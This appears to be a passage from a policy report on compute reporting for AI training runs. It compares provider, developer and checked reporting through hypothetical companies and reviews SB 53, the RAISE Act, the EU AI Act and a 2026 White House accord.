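Company A could send most of the missing information directly to a government, so the provider would never have to handle Company A's secrets. The company knows how it trained its model, who tested the model and which thefts it has discovered. Governments can divide the work between developer and provider in three main ways.

Under full provider reporting, the provider gathers everything officials want and forwards it. The January 2024 proposal came close to this. Full provider reporting works only if the provider can get the information, has no reason to distort it, and is a separate company from the developer.

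Under developer-only reporting, the developer reports to the government and the provider does nothing. Officials need to know which developers exist, have legal authority over them, and be able to impose penalties severe enough to deter false statements.

Under checked reporting, the developer sends the report and the provider confirms only what it can measure, such as the number of chips and the dates of the rental. The provider has to be independent, and somebody in government has to compare its figures with the developer's. Officials still have to trust the developer about its data, its red-teaming and its security.

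### Testing the designs on three developers

Two more invented developers help test these designs. Company B trains on 40,000 H100s in a data centre that it owns. Company C rents 15,000 H100s from each of three cloud providers for 90 days and trains one model on all 45,000.

| Design | Company A (one cloud) | Company B (own data centre) | Company C (three clouds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full provider reporting | Reliable on size; the rest copied from Company A | Company B reports on itself | Three partial reports, or none |
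| Developer-only reporting | Complete if honest | Complete if honest, but officials may not know the cluster exists | Complete if honest |
| Checked reporting | Provider confirms the chips and dates | No cloud provider to confirm anything | Works if all three providers send figures |

Suppose Company A performs 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations but reports only 2 × 10²⁵. Under developer-only reporting, officials would have no evidence against it. Under checked reporting, the provider could point out that the reported figure implies an average utilisation of 6.5 percent, while its meters showed 40,000 busy chips. But if Company A reported 9.5 × 10²⁵, the implied utilisation would be 31 percent instead of 34, and the provider probably couldn't tell the difference. The check therefore exposes large understatements but can miss a small one that puts a developer just under a threshold.

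Company B is both provider and developer. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such firms too, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its computing internal. Company B would then have to report, but there would be no second party to check the report. Other companies have some of the records a cloud provider would have. The chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company meters the building.

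Executive Order 14110 tried to find such clusters by requiring their owners to report them. The requirement applied to clusters with fast links between the machines and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 101,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or half as many working on 8-bit numbers, so Company B would not have had to report its 40,000.

Company C's case shows why the provider's figures have to reach the government directly. At 34 percent utilisation, each of its three clusters performs about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. That total exceeds a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but none of the three providers would see a reportable run. If Company C named only two of its providers, and officials asked only those two, their figures would appear to confirm its false total.

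Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep records and report high-risk customers. This protects the privacy of honest customers, but none of Company C's providers would have grounds for suspicion. A short routine filing on every very large customer would solve this problem. The filing would need only the customer's name, the number and type of chips, and the dates. Customers could consent to it in their contracts. If the filing threshold were 10²⁵ operations, Company C would have to spread its 45,000 chips over about 12 providers to stay below it.

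### What developers already have to report

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have all made developers responsible for reporting. In the United States, six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

| Rule | Training | Testing | Incidents | Who receives the information | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework; no report on data or operations | Large developers summarise risk assessments and their results | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are in danger | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | None required, but large developers must describe any they used |
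| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No audit required |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice at 10²⁵ operations; documents on data, methods and operations | Evaluations, including red-teaming | Serious incidents; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office; the public for a summary of the data | The Commission can test models; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
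| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls during training | An internal team checks the controls | Companies fix problems; no duty to report them | A committee of each company's board | An external auditor that the company hires |

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. When these large developers release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe how any third parties were involved, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national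 security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The statute requires a large developer only to describe its approach to using third parties, and the developer could presumably write that it uses none. The think tank Brookings lists independent assessments among the contents of these frameworks, which suggests a stronger requirement.

SB 53 also leaves a gap on breaches. The theft of model weights qualifies as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied Company A's model on day 80 and had not yet hurt anyone, Company A would not have to report the theft to California. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the brief report required for a qualifying incident contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

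State officials may pass incident reports on to the federal government, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This confidentiality makes it easier for developers to be frank but prevents outsiders from noticing errors. The main protection against lying, described in ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about half a day's rent for Company A's chips.

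SB 53's threshold is also high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer operations than the threshold, so they apparently fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a developer less willing to report could stay under the threshold by stopping training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

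New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely. The act still differs mainly in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creating a state office dedicated to overseeing large developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how thoroughly that office will examine what developers send it.

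The EU's AI Act, which confusingly calls the developer of a model the "provider", requires far more information about training. A developer of a general-purpose model must document where its training data came from, how it designed the model and how many operations the training took, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also publish a summary of the training data. These items resemble the fields of the January 2024 US proposal, but the EU requires them from the developer, which has the information, rather than from the cloud provider.

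Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have stricter duties, including red-teaming, protecting the model against theft and reporting serious incidents. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that they will. Company A passes 10²⁵ operations on the ninth day of its rental. If it is in Paris and plans to sell its model in Europe, its notice could be due before it has used any chips, because it knew from its own plans that it would reach that figure.

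The voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, and submit a report on a model's risks to the AI Office. They also use independent evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also check claims about dangerous abilities by demanding access to a model and appointing experts to test it. But the Act gives cloud companies no role in confirming the number of operations, which is the claim they are best able to check.

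### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models, has an internal team check those controls, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee all of this.

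In December the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date applies to the auditors' work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who starts in the summer. The commitment on board committees is even softer, because the companies "will aim to" have them meet by January 31, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

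The accord creates no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and President Trump called it "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before. In the same article, the computer scientist Robin Jia questions whether the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Auditors could still be useful, because they may see internal records that no cloud provider would. However, their reports go to the board, and a regulator would see them only if the company chose to share them.

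*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though they attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. The two companies run two of the world's largest clouds, but their signatures would have added little to the checking of their customers, because none of the four layers involves a cloud provider.

### Developers beyond the reach of these rules

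Company A has not signed any accord. If its parent is in Shanghai and it sells nothing in Europe, California or New York, it probably has no duty to report to anyone listed in the table. This is the best argument for full provider reporting, because the American provider may be the only party that American officials can compel.

But officials could use the provider's control over the chips without making it write the report. Company A would file its own report with the Commerce Department and receive a reference number, and the provider would not start the rental without that number. BSA preferred a similar arrangement in 2024. Company A would be responsible for any lies in its report, while the provider would be responsible for the chip count and for having asked for the number.

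Heim and colleagues suggest agreements under which an American provider would report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could then share some of the information with the US government. A provider with a customer in Paris might send its figures to the AI Office, which could compare them with the customer's own notice. This would also ease some of the concern about sending information on European companies to American officials.

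### What the monitoring is for

What a provider should confirm depends on what officials want to learn, and the January 2024 proposal was vague about that. Feldgoise and Dohmen, the Georgetown researchers, thought it clearly explained the reasons for identifying customers, but they found no such explanation for monitoring the training of AI models.

Feldgoise and Dohmen's main example was a criminal who never trains a model. Criminals had already used Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, in cyberattacks. A hacker can run such a model on a few rented chips, and reports on large training runs will not cover this use. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that officials might do better to look for dangerous deployments, if that was technically possible. It is mostly not possible from outside the machine, because a provider cannot tell a request for a phishing email from a request for a recipe.

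They also objected to the proposal's description of a covered model as one with "potential capabilities" useful in cyberattacks. They thought this could include any model that can write computer code, as most recent language models can. Dangerous abilities may also appear only after several rounds of training, so a report filed at the start of development could describe a model that did not yet raise concerns.

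Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the AI reports to wait for allies, so they advised the bureau to proceed with customer identification alone, improve it with the providers, and build an online system that could later accept AI reports. This order makes sense because every design needs the customer's real name. Officials cannot add up Company C's three rentals if it used a different shell company for each. As of spring 2026, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share the results with the government.

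Heim and colleagues put more weight on checking what developers report. They observed that Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the computing power used in training, any use of biological sequence data, and the results of safety tests, but specified no way to verify this information. A cloud provider could independently check only the computing power.

The two positions are compatible if the government asks providers for very little. Officials can learn who Company A is from customer identification. If providers also report the number of chips and the dates, officials can estimate how large its training could have been, without anyone having to judge what the model can do. The case for adding these figures has become stronger since 2024, because European developers now have to report the number of training operations themselves, and officials could easily compare that number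 with the provider's figures.

A government with a clearer purpose would also ask cloud companies fewer questions. If officials want early warning that a developer is approaching the frontier, they need size and dates. If they fear theft by a foreign intelligence service, they need to know who can open the weights, and should ask the developer or its auditor.

### When the provider has a stake in the developer

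A provider's figures are a useful check only if the provider has no strong reason to change them. Many leading developers have close ties to the companies that supply their chips. Heim and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples, while Google trains its models in its own data centres. They warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer moves quickly.

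Suppose Company A is worth $20 billion and its provider owns 10 percent of it, a stake worth $2 billion. If an honest report delayed the new model and cut Company A's value by a fifth, the provider would lose $400 million. Under the January 2024 proposal, the maximum civil penalty for a false report on this rental would have been about $346 million. Even if the provider were certain of being caught, it might lose less money by filing a false report.

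A cloud company that owns no stake in a customer can still have a reason to be lenient if it depends on the customer for revenue. A small cloud company that earned half its revenue from Company A could hardly afford to suspend it.

If the provider competes with Company A, the danger is almost the opposite, because the provider would have little reason to protect Company A and might report it too readily or learn from its answers. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024), Tim Fist asks whether a French AI company would want its American cloud supplier to track what kinds of models it was developing, since the supplier is often a direct competitor. Under full provider reporting, Company A would have to describe its data, methods and test results to that competitor. Checked reporting reduces this problem, because the provider sends only figures from its own bookings and meters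 and learns nothing new.

A cloud provider can be both an investor in a developer and its competitor. Google has invested in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells a rival model. Google has reasons to want Anthropic to succeed and reasons to want its secrets, so officials could not predict whether its reports would be biased for or against Anthropic. They are safer asking Google for numbers that somebody else can verify.

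### Audits, whistleblowers and licences

Somebody therefore has to check the providers. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* criticised the January 2024 proposal for focusing on providers' written procedures and barely addressing whether providers followed them. A provider could write an excellent manual for identifying customers and never use it.

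An auditor could test the reports by counting chips. Suppose a provider owns 300,000 AI chips and reports that customers rent 210,000 and that it uses 50,000 itself. The other 40,000 should be idle. If the electricity meter shows that they are running, the provider has left out a customer as large as Company A or has understated its own use. The auditor needs a reliable total for this check. Heim and colleagues support a registry in which companies report sales and transfers of advanced chips, so that the total would not depend on the provider's word. The same check would work on Company B, which has no provider but has chips and an electricity bill.

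Heim and colleagues also recommend unannounced spot checks and accept that the government would need more staff to carry them out. The two full-time employees in the Commerce Department's plan could not do many. If officials relied on private auditors instead, it would be better for them to choose the auditor, or at least receive its report directly, because an auditor that the provider hires, pays and can replace has some of the same incentives as a provider with one large customer.

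Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters don't record, such as a manager's order to leave a rental out of a report. SB 53 strengthens legal protection for developers' employees who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That protection mainly covers staff who assess and manage serious risks. An engineer at a company that only provides cloud services would not qualify, even though they may be the one who sees 40,000 chips running under a false customer name. The engineer could use the channel that the state must give the public for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Legislature's digest, but a hidden training run is not an incident under the law. Reporting one might also break a confidentiality agreement or the rules on disclosing customer records. A federal scheme could explicitly protect such reports, at far less cost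 than inspections, but it would still depend on someone knowing about the violation and being willing to risk their career.

In the most far-reaching proposal, Heim and colleagues suggest that governments might license cloud providers as they license operators of other critical infrastructure, with rules to keep providers independent of their customers. A provider that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to advanced chips. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law to limit the partnerships most likely to produce false reports.

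The threat of losing a general cloud licence would be weak, because hospitals, banks and government departments run on the largest clouds, and no regulator would shut one down over a false chip count. A licence that covered only very large AI clusters would be easier to withdraw, because the provider could go on serving its other customers. It could also apply to Company B's data centre, where there is no outside provider to confirm anything. But new cloud companies would need permission to compete with the few that already operate at this scale, some of which are also the developers' investors and rivals. Routine filings, chip counts and protection for whistleblowers don't have this drawback, and a government could introduce them first and see how many false reports they uncovered.
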